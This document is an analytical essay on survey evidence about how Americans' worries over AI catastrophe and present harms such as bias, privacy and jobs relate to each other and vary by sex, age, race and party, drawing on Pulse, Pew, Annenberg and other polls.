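People's attitudes are identical in all four rows, and the first factor always accounts for more than half of the variance, but the rows differ in whether a researcher would notice a second factor. A common rule is to keep a factor if its eigenvalue is above 1. A stricter method, parallel analysis, keeps it only if its eigenvalue is higher than unrelated answers would produce by chance. With sixteen questions and 403 people, that threshold is about 1.3 for the second factor, which would fail if the questionnaire had two catastrophic worries and barely pass if it had three. Clearer Thinking's list had one worry clearly about civilisation-scale harm, so it could easily have missed a second factor.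 Hoes and Gilardi set out to measure both kinds of risk, so they had a much better chance of finding one.

The studies also asked people for different things. Clearer Thinking asked how concerned they were, and some people worry more than others about nearly everything. Such a tendency raises all of a person's worry ratings together, but should have less effect on their estimates of what will happen in the next ten years. Say that likelihood ratings correlate at 0.60 within each kind of risk and at 0.20 between kinds, so that the factors correlate at 0.33. Say also that a worry rating is 70% likelihood judgement and 30% general proneness to worry, measured as shares of variance, and that the two are unrelated. The correlations between worry ratings are then:

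- within each kind: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72
- between kinds: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44

The factors behind the worry ratings correlate at 0.61 (0.44 / 0.72), almost twice as high as before. The same people would appear to have two separate opinions about what AI will do, but their feelings about it would look closer to a single worry.

The difference could be reversed for capability ratings, because anyone who thinks AI will be very powerful may rate it as capable of every kind of harm. Comparing two studies that also differ in their samples and questions can't settle this. Settling it would require a survey in which the same people rate how likely each risk is and how much it worries them.

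A correlation between only two factors can't show that general concern is a real attitude underlying them. A model in which the two factors correlate at 0.6 and a model in which both depend on a third factor fit the data equally well. With three or more kinds of risk, a model with one shared source makes predictions that the data can contradict.

### Older scales of AI threat and anxiety

Psychologists were dividing fear of AI into parts well before ChatGPT, though rarely into present harms and catastrophe. An early scale by Liang and Lee produced a single score by adding up four fears from the Chapman Survey of American Fears, including robots that replace workers and robots that make their own decisions.

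*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) separately measures how threatening people find four functions of AI: recognising things, predicting them, recommending actions and making decisions. In autumn 2019, 891 members of a German online panel each rated these functions in one setting: loans, hiring or medicine. Their answers formed four related factors, one for each function. On a five-point scale of threat, AI that detects diseases averaged 1.8, while AI that decides whom to hire averaged 4.4. None of the scale's twelve statements was about catastrophe, so the study could not test whether fear of catastrophe forms a separate factor.

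The combined scale's alpha nevertheless ranged from 0.91 to 0.94 across settings, which implies an average correlation between statements of about 0.44 to 0.58. So although people distinguished four kinds of threat, those who felt more threatened than others by one kind usually felt more threatened by the rest too.

The widely used AI Anxiety Scale also has separate parts that form a coherent total. Its 21 items cover anxiety about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, its effects on society, and human-like AI. In *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of university music students, the four-part structure fitted the answers adequately, and the whole scale had an alpha of 0.952. That implies an average correlation of 0.49 between items, close to the correlations in surveys of AI worries.

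The human-like part is a poor measure of concern about catastrophic risk. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* quotes one of its statements, "I find humanoid AI techniques/products scary". A person can agree with that without expecting a humanoid robot to cause a catastrophe. *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety* (2020) groups eight factors in pairs under four broader dimensions. The number of factors varies between scales partly because researchers asked about different things.

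One of these studies does measure something like fear of losing control to AI. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed 1,151 adults between July and October 2024. Fear of what they call a "cybernetic revolt", measured with statements such as "AI may one day act against human control", formed a separate factor from anxiety about AI replacing jobs. People's scores on the two correlated at 0.417. Measurement error weakens such a correlation, and dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for it:

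0.417 / √(0.81 × 0.96) = 0.47

If general concern is the only thing the two fears share, and it affects both equally, it accounts for a little under half of the variation in each. The remaining variation, more than half, could have different predictors for each fear.

Sex may be one. Women scored 0.15 points higher than men on fear of revolt, while men scored 0.11 points higher on job anxiety. Neither difference survives Uğur and Dursun's correction for multiple tests, so they treat both as exploratory. What matters here, however, is the gap between the two differences. Their t-values (each difference divided by its standard error) are 2.06 for revolt and −2.07 for jobs. Allowing for the correlation between the fears, the gap in standard errors is:

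(2.06 + 2.07) / √(2 × (1 − 0.417)) = 3.8

This is fairly strong evidence that sex predicts the two fears differently in this sample, even though its link to either fear alone is weak. But the comparison was chosen after the results were known, which makes it less convincing. Participants were recruited through mailing lists, social media and public institutions, so they don't represent any country's population. Several t-values in the paper's regression table don't match the coefficients and standard errors next to them, though the figures for men and women are consistent.

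### A test of campaign messages

One experiment seems at first to show that the public sees existential risk as different from other AI risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested eighteen messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six topics: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

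The researchers used maximum difference scaling, in which respondents see four messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. Each person completed fifteen rounds and saw each message about three times. Jobs ranked highest on average, followed by children, and existential risk ranked last.

In the detailed results, existential risk performed worst or second-worst of the themes for most groups, but ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract nonetheless calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

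These three messages were less compelling than the alternatives, as their low score shows. That isn't evidence that worry about extinction is a separate attitude, because average scores don't show whether the people most worried about jobs are also the most worried about extinction.

The individual answers would not help much either, because the method is a kind of forced choice. If each person's scores for six themes must add up to zero, and every theme's scores have the same variance, the average correlation between themes is −1 / (6 − 1), or −0.20, regardless of what people feel. Even worries that correlate at +0.50 when people rate them freely would correlate negatively on average.

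Concern about existential risk is close to concern about jobs when people can report both, a sign of how much the question format matters. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs. The three-point gap means little because the figures come from different questions.

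The qualities that make a message compelling also differ from those that make a risk worrying. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. That might explain why warnings of extinction don't lead to petitions, but it doesn't mean people ignore them, since Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did raise ratings of existential risk. With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen message can lower a theme's average. A message about an AI therapist did this for mental health, which would otherwise have scored about zero, the midpoint.

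One result of the test hints at a role for ideology, but it is hard to interpret. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk that stops short of extinction, appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trump voters may fear such weapons more than others do, or they may care less about inequality, which would leave more of their votes in the test for other messages.

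## Agreement with risk, ethics and acceleration statements in the Pulse surveys

Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* allows a more direct comparison of who holds each worry, because it put statements about catastrophe and about present harms to the same large sample. Pulse is a survey of US adults that the think tank runs mainly to track attitudes to charity. The first wave ran from July to September 2024. Its 4,890 respondents said how far they agreed with three positions on AI, which in substance were:

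- Danger: advanced AI could come to pose a significant danger to humanity, so it needs research, oversight, regulation or even a pause.
- Ethics: problems such as biased algorithms and privacy harms deserve more attention than speculative harms.
- Acceleration: AI should advance as fast as possible so that people get its benefits, and worrying about risks should not slow it down.

Each statement makes two claims. The first statement has no obvious answer for someone who fears AI but dislikes regulation, and the second has none for someone who worries equally about bias and extinction.

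A second wave ran from February to April 2025 with about 5,600 respondents, of whom 2,818 rated the AI statements. In a comment on *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024), Moss explains that the team had wanted to run the survey monthly but switched to a quarterly plan when its funding changed. A third wave was due later in 2025, but the think tank's chief executive lists only the second in a review of that year's work (Davis, 2025).

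Respondents came from CloudResearch's online panels, whose members choose to join. To estimate national averages, Rethink Priorities used multilevel regression and poststratification. It modelled how answers vary with age, sex, race, education, income, party, region and state, then applied the model to the estimated number of Americans with each combination of those traits. This corrects for having too many graduates in the sample, for example, but not for other differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the effective altruism movement, paid for the first wave.

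### A comparison that most people did not treat as one

In 2024, people who agreed more with the danger statement tended to agree more with the ethics statement (0.49) and less with the acceleration statement (−0.34). The correlation between agreement with the ethics and acceleration statements was −0.18. These are Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of people's answers instead of the scores themselves.

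The 0.49 is surprising because the ethics statement asks people to put bias and privacy above "speculative" harms, which presumably include an AI takeover. Suppose everyone had answered it purely as a comparison, according to how much more they worry about ethics than about danger. If the two worries vary equally and correlate at 0.48, the average between worries in Clearer Thinking's survey, the answers would correlate with worry about danger at:

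−√((1 − 0.48) / 2) = −0.51

The actual figure is about as large but in the opposite direction, close to what you would expect if the statement had contained no comparison.

These answers can be consistent, since a person can believe that AI may one day threaten humanity and still want governments to start with the harms that are already happening. But respondents may also have focused on the words about bias and privacy and overlooked the rest of the statement.

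In the second wave, Rethink Priorities tested how much the comparison affected agreement. About half of the people who rated the AI statements saw a new version, "Ethics", which expressed concern about issues such as biased algorithms and privacy violations and left out speculative harms. The other half saw the comparison, now labelled "Ethics over speculation". On a scale from −3 to +3, "Ethics" averaged 1.4 and "Ethics over speculation" 1.0. With about 1,400 people in each half, that gap is far too large to be chance (about seven standard errors, if answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points). The danger statement averaged 1.2 and the acceleration statement −0.3.

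The table shows the 2024 coefficients alongside the direction of the 2025 correlations. No respondent saw both ethics statements, so the two can't be correlated with each other.

| Pair of answers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger and "Ethics over speculation" | +0.49 | Positive |
| Danger and "Ethics" | Not asked | Positive, and higher than for "Ethics over speculation" |
| Danger and acceleration | −0.34 | Negative |
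| "Ethics over speculation" and acceleration | −0.18 | Negative |
| "Ethics" and acceleration | Not asked | Negative |
| Worry in daily life and each risk statement | – | Positive |
| Worry in daily life and acceleration | – | Negative |

So some people did notice the comparison. The people most likely to object to it are those who take catastrophe seriously and don't want it dismissed as speculation. If they rated the statement lower, that would explain both its lower average and its lower correlation with danger. The 0.49 from 2024 would then be, if anything, a little too low as a measure of how closely concern about bias and privacy goes with concern about catastrophe.

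### Who agrees with each statement

The next table combines both waves. A dash means that Rethink Priorities doesn't single out a pattern in its written results, though there may be one. The last column comes from a separate question about how much people worry in their daily lives about AI's effects on them and on society.

| Trait | Danger | Ethics | Acceleration | Worry in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
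| Sex | Women agree more | Women agree more | Women agree less | Women worry more |
| Age | Older adults agree more | Older adults agree more | Older adults agree less | – |
| Party (2025) | Democrats agree most, Republicans least | Democrats agree most, Republicans least | Republicans least opposed | Democrats worry most, Republicans least |
| Race (2024) | Only White adults reliably rate it above ethics | Similar across groups | White adults most opposed | – |
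| Income (2025) | – | – | – | Lower-income adults worry more |

Sex, age and party each predict agreement with the danger and ethics statements in the same direction, including both versions of the ethics statement in 2025. This is the best evidence so far that the two concerns share predictors. A general tendency among women or older people to agree with statements can't explain this pattern, because both groups agree less with acceleration.

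The sex difference fits Clearer Thinking's finding that women worry more about AI overall. Uğur and Dursun found that women scored higher on fear of an AI revolt and men scored higher on job anxiety. The Pulse result doesn't contradict this, because none of the Pulse statements is about jobs.

Age differences were clearest among the oldest and youngest adults. In 2025, adults aged 65 and over stood out for agreeing with the risk statements and opposing acceleration. People aged 18 to 24 and Asian Americans were the only groups whose average view of acceleration was slightly positive. Jamie E and David_Moss report that every age group leaned against acceleration in the first wave, so the youngest adults may account for some of the very small national shift toward it between the waves.

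The table omits education because the written results describe no pattern for it on any AI question. Income appears only for worry in daily life. This gap is unfortunate because someone applying for a loan might see a bias or privacy problem differently from someone who owns shares in technology companies.

A predictor can also have the same direction for both worries but differ in strength. If the gap between Democrats and Republicans were 0.5 points for ethics and 0.3 for danger, Democrats would agree more with both, but party would still separate the two worries somewhat. The smallest difference between the two party gaps that the 2025 survey could detect is about 0.2 points, assuming that answers have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the two worries correlate at about 0.5, and each party makes up a third of the roughly 1,400 people who saw a given ethics statement. Weighting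 makes this minimum a little larger. The survey data could therefore be used to rule out a big difference between the predictors of danger and ethics, but this would require a direct test, and the published comparison treats each statement separately.

### Race and the worry about bias

Race is the one trait that may predict the two concerns differently. Rethink Priorities found that support for the ethics statement was about the same in every racial group, even though biased software is more likely to harm some groups than others. But only White adults reliably agreed more with the danger statement than with the ethics statement.

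The "only White adults reliably" result could come from sample size alone, so it may not show that race predicts concern about catastrophe but not concern about bias and privacy. A sample of 4,890 that mirrors the US adult population includes nearly 3,000 White adults and roughly 300 Asian adults, so the margin of error is about three times as wide for Asian adults. The same 0.1-point gap between danger and ethics would be clear among White respondents and undetectable among Asian respondents.

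The even support for the ethics statement is easier to trust, but the statement combines bias with privacy, which concerns everybody. Converse's exception for questions about visible social groups suggests that people would divide over racial bias in particular, and combining it with privacy could easily hide that division. Clearer Thinking, which asked about bias and discrimination separately, found a small link to conservatism.

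The results on daily worry make the racial pattern less clear because Rethink Priorities contradicts itself. In its summary, it lists White adults among the more worried groups in 2025, but in its detailed results it reports that non-White respondents worry more. The second version is consistent with its remark that Asian Americans reported more worry than White Americans, which it found surprising because Asian Americans slightly favoured acceleration. If that is right, some people worry about what AI will do to their own lives but still want it to advance quickly.

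### How far party divides the answers

In 2025, Democrats agreed most with all three risk statements, followed by Independents and then Republicans, and worry in daily life showed the same order. Independents were about as negative about acceleration as Democrats. Republicans were less negative but did not favour it on average. Only the youngest adults and Asian Americans had a positive average.

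Pulse also asked people to rate AI risk as a cause, alongside nine others such as cancer research and climate change, and here party hardly mattered. In 2024, Democrats gave climate change an average importance of 8.7 out of 10 and Republicans 5.8. Both gave cancer research about 9. Rethink Priorities reports that AI risk looked more like cancer research than like climate change. It was still among the causes with fairly even support in 2025, according to Jacomassi, in *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?*

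Party may appear to matter for the danger statement but not for the cause because the gap is small in both cases. Rethink Priorities describes the order of the parties on the danger statement, and the parties can fall in a clear order even when the gap between them is small. Another possible explanation is that the second half of the statement calls for oversight, regulation or a pause. A Republican who takes the danger seriously but distrusts regulators could call AI risk an important cause and still hesitate over the statement. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025 offers some support for this. It found that AI "is not a polarized issue" but that the parties differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

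Democrats and Republicans rated AI risk about the same, although Democrats rated most of the ten causes higher. If Republicans give lower ratings in general, AI risk must rank higher among their priorities than among Democrats'. A forced ranking of the causes could therefore make Republicans look more concerned about AI risk than Democrats.

Pulse reported these figures by party but reported none by ideology, and a conservative Democrat or a libertarian Republican may see regulation quite differently from the rest of their party. The data also predate mid-2025, and opinion has kept changing. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

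### Concern about harm, or agreement with anything cautious

Rethink Priorities suggests that people who agree with both the risk and ethics statements have "a general appreciation of potential harms from AI development". After the second wave, it contrasted this broad concern with the attitudes of advocates who focus on one kind of risk. Other surveys on this subject suggest a similar general concern, but people who agree with any statement that sounds responsible could give the same answers.

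That suspicion is partly justified, because Pulse respondents approve of a great deal. Rethink Priorities reports that even the lowest-rated causes in 2025 averaged 7.4 out of 10 for importance. Agreeing that AI could endanger humanity also evidently doesn't require much worry, since 56% of US adults in the same wave said they worried about AI "not at all" or "only a little bit". The danger statement is easy to agree with because it also calls for research and oversight.

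The question about daily worry is the best evidence against this reading. It measures how much people worry, not whether they agree with a statement, and the answers still correlated positively with every risk statement and negatively with acceleration. Rethink Priorities also excluded respondents who repeatedly claimed to recognise invented items or failed attention checks, which should have removed some of the respondents who agree most carelessly. It won't have removed them all, since an estimated 8% of adults would still claim to have heard of "Globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers made up.

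So the link between danger and ethics is probably real, though cautious wording may have raised the averages and strengthened the correlation somewhat.

### Whether acceleration is the opposite pole

People may differ mainly in whether they want AI to go faster or slower. If so, agreement with the danger and ethics statements would correlate because both appeal to people who want it to go slower, and the main division would be between those two statements and the acceleration statement. The averages seem to support this. In 2024, Rethink Priorities estimated that about 73% of US adults would agree more with the danger statement than with the acceleration statement, and the figure for ethics was similar.

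If that were the whole explanation, danger and ethics should no longer correlate among people who feel the same way about acceleration. A partial correlation estimates this from the three coefficients:

(0.49 − 0.34 × 0.18) / √((1 − 0.34²) × (1 − 0.18²)) = 0.46

Views on acceleration account for almost none of the link, but yes-saying distorts this calculation by raising all three correlations. The table corrects for yes-saying, assuming that it accounts for the same share of the variance in every answer and is unrelated to people's real opinions.

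| Share of variance from yes-saying | Danger and ethics | Danger and acceleration | Ethics and acceleration | Danger and ethics, at equal views on acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | −0.34 | −0.18 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.43 | −0.49 | −0.31 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.68 | −0.48 | 0.06 |

How much the danger and ethics answers have in common apart from acceleration depends heavily on a quantity that Pulse did not measure. They still have a good deal in common if it is 10%, but almost nothing if it is 20%, in which case a single scale from "slow down" to "speed up" would describe all three answers well.

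The 20% row is hard to believe, though, because it requires danger and acceleration to correlate at −0.68. Two single survey answers rarely correlate that strongly, since each contains a fair amount of random error. That error also means that one answer about acceleration measures people's views on it imperfectly. Holding the answer constant therefore removes too little, and the last column is somewhat too high in every row but the third, where little is left to remove.

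The demographic results also suggest that opposition to acceleration is partly a separate attitude from concern about AI, so the two don't fit on a single scale. Independents were as negative about acceleration as Democrats, although they fell between the two parties on all the risk statements. In 2024, White adults opposed acceleration more than other groups did, while support for the ethics statement hardly varied by race. Opposition to acceleration overlaps more with worry about danger than with worry about bias and privacy, which makes sense because slowing AI down is a more obvious response to a possible catastrophe than to a biased loan decision.

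## Types of worried people in Pew's national panel

Even if two worries correlate strongly across the public, a minority of people may hold only one of them. Researchers can look for such minorities with latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. Researchers don't define these groups, called latent classes, in advance.

The model assumes that class membership is the only reason answers go together. Within a class, a person's answer to one question gives no clue to their answer to another. Suppose that half of all people worry about biased decisions, half worry about extinction, and there are two classes of equal size. The classes could differ in how much people worry or in what they worry about:

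| The classes differ in | Class 1: bias | Class 1: extinction | Class 2: bias | Class 2: extinction | Everyone: both worries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much people worry | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 41% | +0.64 |
| What people worry about | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 9% | −0.64 |

In the first row the classes are steps on a ladder, and a single score for overall worry would describe people just as well. In the second row they are different types of worrier, and a single score would be useless. (A real analysis needs more than two questions to find the classes.)

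The model will produce classes even if no types exist, just as you can sort a crowd into short, medium and tall people although their heights have no gaps. So finding four classes is evidence of four types only if the classes cross, meaning that one class worries more than another about some harms and less about others.

### Four classes from nine questions

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) applied the method to answers from 5,255 US adults in August 2024. The data came from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Pew recruits its members by randomly sampling home addresses, so the panel represents the country better than the opt-in panels behind Pulse and Clearer Thinking's survey.

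Six of the nine questions asked how concerned people were, on a five-point scale, about:

- bias in decisions made by AI
- AI impersonating people
- misuse of personal information
- inaccurate information from AI
- weaker human connection
- job losses

The other three questions were about whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they would trust it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone too far or not far enough. None of the nine questions was about catastrophe. The study can therefore show only whether worries about different present harms occur together. It can't identify people who fear extinction but not bias, or the reverse.

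| Class | Share of adults | Answers to the six concern questions | Distrust AI with important decisions | Regulation has not gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, with 46–63% "not at all" or "not too" concerned | – | Evenly divided |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | 54–76% "somewhat concerned" | 46% | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | 48–59% "very concerned" | 68% | 65% |
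| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | 74–94% "extremely concerned" | 79% | 67% |

Rafe and colleagues' class profiles suggest that Americans range along a single continuum from low to high concern, although the paper concludes that they form "qualitatively distinct subgroups" instead. On all six worries, the most common answer rises by one step from each class to the next, from "somewhat" to "very" to "extremely". No class is alarmed about jobs but relaxed about privacy. Even the AI Ambivalent mostly look like people who worry less, since 44% are more excited than concerned about AI, the highest share of any class.

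The statistics for choosing the number of classes support the same conclusion. The Bayesian information criterion scores a model on fit, with a penalty for each extra parameter, and lower is better. It kept falling from one class (114,064) to seven (97,584), the most the researchers tried. They chose four because the improvement slowed after that and the fifth class would have held only 1.5% of people. This is a reasonable way to get a manageable summary, but if people vary smoothly in how much they worry, dividing them into more classes will keep improving the fit.

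Answers to 26 of the 36 pairs of questions were also still related within classes, although the model's central assumption is that they are unrelated. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to questions sharing a response format, which is plausible. The same pattern would also appear if people within a class still differed in how worried they were.

Two answers depart from the ladder. Demand for regulation hardly rises between the two most worried classes. When people compared AI drivers with human ones, Moderate Skeptics favoured humans most, averaging 2.64 on a four-point scale, against 2.42 for Extreme Alarm. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to distrust and describe Moderate Skeptics as the second most distrustful class, but in their own figures both of the more worried classes distrust AI much more, so the result remains unexplained. Neither departure concerns which harms people worry about,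 so the ladder still describes worry about present harms well.

### Who belongs to each class

The next table shows how several traits predict group membership, adjusting for the other traits in the model. Each figure is an odds ratio relative to Concerned Pragmatists. For example, the ratio of 1.96 in the first row means that if there were 20 AI Ambivalent women for every 100 Concerned Pragmatist women, there would be about 39 AI Ambivalent men for every 100 Concerned Pragmatist men. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

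| Trait | AI Ambivalent | Moderate Skeptics | Extreme Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | 1.96 | 1.19 | (0.90) |
| Aged 65 or over, compared with 30–49 | 0.49 | (0.86) | 0.70 |
| Black, compared with White | (1.28) | (1.02) | 1.40 |
| Hispanic, compared with White | 1.64 | (1.23) | (1.02) |
| Republican, compared with Democrat | (1.02) | (0.81) | 1.20 |
| Independent, compared with Democrat | (1.30) | 2.09 | (0.79) |
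| Each step on the ideology scale | (0.97) | (0.97) | 0.90 |
| Each higher income bracket | 0.95 | (1.02) | (0.99) |

The results for sex are consistent with classes that form a single scale of worry. The ratios for men fall steadily as the classes get more worried, with most of the difference at the least worried end. Age does not fit this pattern, because people over 65 are less likely than the middle-aged to be in either the least or the most worried class. They differ from the middle-aged more in how rarely they hold extreme views than in how much they worry on average, though this may only reflect a tendency to avoid the ends of a response scale.

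The higher odds of Extreme Alarm among Black respondents fit the idea that people worry more about AI when automated decisions in policing or lending are more likely to hurt them. But that class is based on all six worries together, so a more direct test would be whether race predicts concern about bias more strongly than concern about, say, inaccurate information.

The result for ideology is hard to use because its direction is unclear. Rafe and colleagues interpret the odds ratio of 0.90 to mean that liberals are slightly more likely to be in Extreme Alarm, and their regression table labels the scale as running from liberal to conservative. But their list of variables has it running from very conservative to very liberal. If the regression used that order, conservatives are more likely to be in Extreme Alarm. Whichever direction is right, moving from one end of the five-point scale to the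 other multiplies the odds by 0.90⁴, or about 0.66. That effect is modest, and smaller than the effect of being a man on the odds of being in the least worried class.

Age, sex, race, education, income, politics and place of residence together predict little. The model's pseudo-R² is 0.025, which means that including these traits improves the fit by only 2.5% over a model without them. Clearer Thinking's small survey also found that personal traits are weak predictors of how much someone worries.

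### Worry about AI and worry about traffic

The same respondents rated six driving hazards in their community as a major problem (1), a minor problem (2) or no problem (3). Aggressive driving averaged 1.35 in the Extreme Alarm class, 1.41 among Concerned Pragmatists and 1.61 among Moderate Skeptics. The Extreme Alarm class rated every hazard as more serious than any other class did, though it barely differed from the Concerned Pragmatists on speeding and on drivers distracted by phones. The two less worried classes gave all six hazards the least serious ratings.

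Drunk drivers and speeding have nothing to do with AI, so some of what looks like general concern about AI is probably a wider tendency to see hazards as serious. Rafe and colleagues suggest that the link was strongest for phone distraction because phones are technology too. The averages give this explanation little support, because the gap between the most and least worried classes is 0.26 points for phone distraction and 0.25 for risks to cyclists and pedestrians.

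They attribute the wider tendency to cultural worldviews, following a theory that people's values and social loyalties determine which dangers they take seriously. The survey didn't measure worldviews, and there are more ordinary explanations. People who tend to choose the strongest answer would say they are "extremely concerned" about AI and call speeding a "major problem". Some people may also live near worse roads and in places where AI threatens more jobs.

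A characteristic can predict both AI worries without revealing much about how people view AI. For example, women might worry more than men about AI bias and AI catastrophe, but also about traffic. Researchers could check for this by comparing the AI worries of men and women who are equally worried about traffic.

### Segments that include benefits

The groups look more like real types when the questions also cover expected benefits. *Whose AI?* (Bao, Krause and colleagues, 2022) used latent class analysis to sort 2,700 Americans from an earlier national survey, conducted in 2020, by the risks and benefits they saw in AI.

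| Segment | Share | View of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 33.3% | Risks outweigh benefits |
| Ambivalent | 28.5% | High risks and high benefits |
| Tepid | 24.0% | Slightly more benefits than risks |
| Ambiguous | 7.5% | Moderate risks and benefits |
| Indifferent | 6.6% | Low risks and benefits |

These segments can't be ordered on a single scale, because the ambivalent see high risks without being negative about AI overall. (They are almost the opposite of the AI Ambivalent in the Pew data, who see little to worry about.) But the segments differ in how people weigh risks against benefits, which is a separate matter from whether different people fear different kinds of harm. Two people who see high risks could be in different segments only because one of them expects AI to cure diseases.

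### How the parties drew level

According to Rafe and colleagues, Bao and colleagues found in 2020 that attitudes to AI were "not overtly politicized". Pew later found a gap between the parties, and the next table shows how it closed. The 2021 figure for Republicans is based on the gap of about 15 points reported in Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The other figures come from Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

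| More concerned than excited | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | About 46% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% |

The national figure only fell from 52% to 50% between 2023 and 2025, but it dropped nine points among Republicans and rose five among Democrats.

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 may explain part of this, since he favours rapid AI development. It can't explain all of it, because most of the rise among Democrats came before 2023, under a Democratic president.

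Trust in the government follows the presidency more closely. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans between 2024 and February 2026, and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The parties had been equally doubtful that companies would develop AI responsibly, but by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more doubtful.

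So two people can be equally concerned about AI and want different things done about it.

### Party gaps in separate worries

A survey from June and July 2026 shows that a nearly level overall figure can hide large differences. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults what effect AI would have over the next ten years on the country and on particular areas of life. The table gives the share in each party who expected a negative effect, using figures from the Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

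| Expected effect of AI on | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Accuracy of news and information | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| The environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |

With samples of this size, a party gap needs to be about seven points to be statistically significant. The overall gap is smaller than that, but all six gaps for particular areas exceed it. Democrats were also more pessimistic than Republicans in each of the seven other areas the centre asked about in the spring.

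Democrats are more pessimistic than Republicans about every item on the list but barely more pessimistic about AI overall. This may be because the overall question asks people to weigh harms against benefits, and people who expect serious harms can also expect large benefits. In the spring, 57% in each party expected AI to help medical research. The list may also leave out things that worry Republicans more. Either way, the overall answer is a poor guide to people's specific worries.

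A 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults also found a partisan gap on jobs, with 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking jobs in their household (The Star, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). In Anthropic's large survey of late 2025, the parties were only five points apart on job loss. The gap may have widened since, but the Reuters/Ipsos question was about people's own households rather than jobs in general.

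The parties agree more about priorities. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar support among Democrats and Republicans for keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in September for the poll, which was released in October. Democrats put more stress on the environment, and Republicans on economic growth and competition with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Democrats were also more likely to think AI was developing too quickly (76%, compared with 54% of Republicans). Someone who wants AI kept under control may still not want to slow it down if doing so would help China.

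Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) ran the Wisconsin survey in October 2025 and report in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two levels of risk to society. The parties were therefore level even among the most worried, so a difference in how strongly they feel doesn't reconcile the Wisconsin results with the 24-point gap that YouGov found in September 2026 in the share who call the risks "very serious". The remaining explanations are a change in opinion over the following year or a difference in question wording. Annenberg's overall question showed no widening between spring and summer 2026, so any change in opinion either came late or affected some questions more than others.

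The age gap depends on the question even more than the party gap does. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 59% of people aged 65 and over and 55% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 30% of the older group and 47% of the younger group expected AI to be bad for the country. Older people may be unexcited about AI without expecting it to do much damage, and they more often answered that they weren't sure. The age pattern is also changing quickly. In 2021, only 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited.

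None of these polls measured each party's concern about bias and extinction side by side. The closest is a YouGov survey of 2,177 adult citizens from February and March 2026, which covered technology in general. The last column gives each party gap in standard deviations, which makes common and rare worries easier to compare. This conversion assumes that each worry follows a bell curve and that people say they are "very" or "somewhat" concerned once their level of worry passes a certain point.

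| Concern about technology | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the environment | 75% | 39% | +36 | +0.95 |
| Effect on discrimination | 70% | 44% | +26 | +0.68 |
| Effect on economic inequality | 70% | 44% | +26 | +0.68 |
| Ending the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 | +0.23 |
| Effect on moral values | 63% | 75% | −12 | −0.34 |

Democrats worry more about both discrimination and extinction, but the gap with Republicans is about three times as large for discrimination. The two gaps differ by 17 points, which is more than three standard errors even with a generous allowance for weighting. This fits Clearer Thinking's survey, where conservatives worried less about inequality and bias, and Converse's expectation that ordinary people divide most readily over visible social groups.

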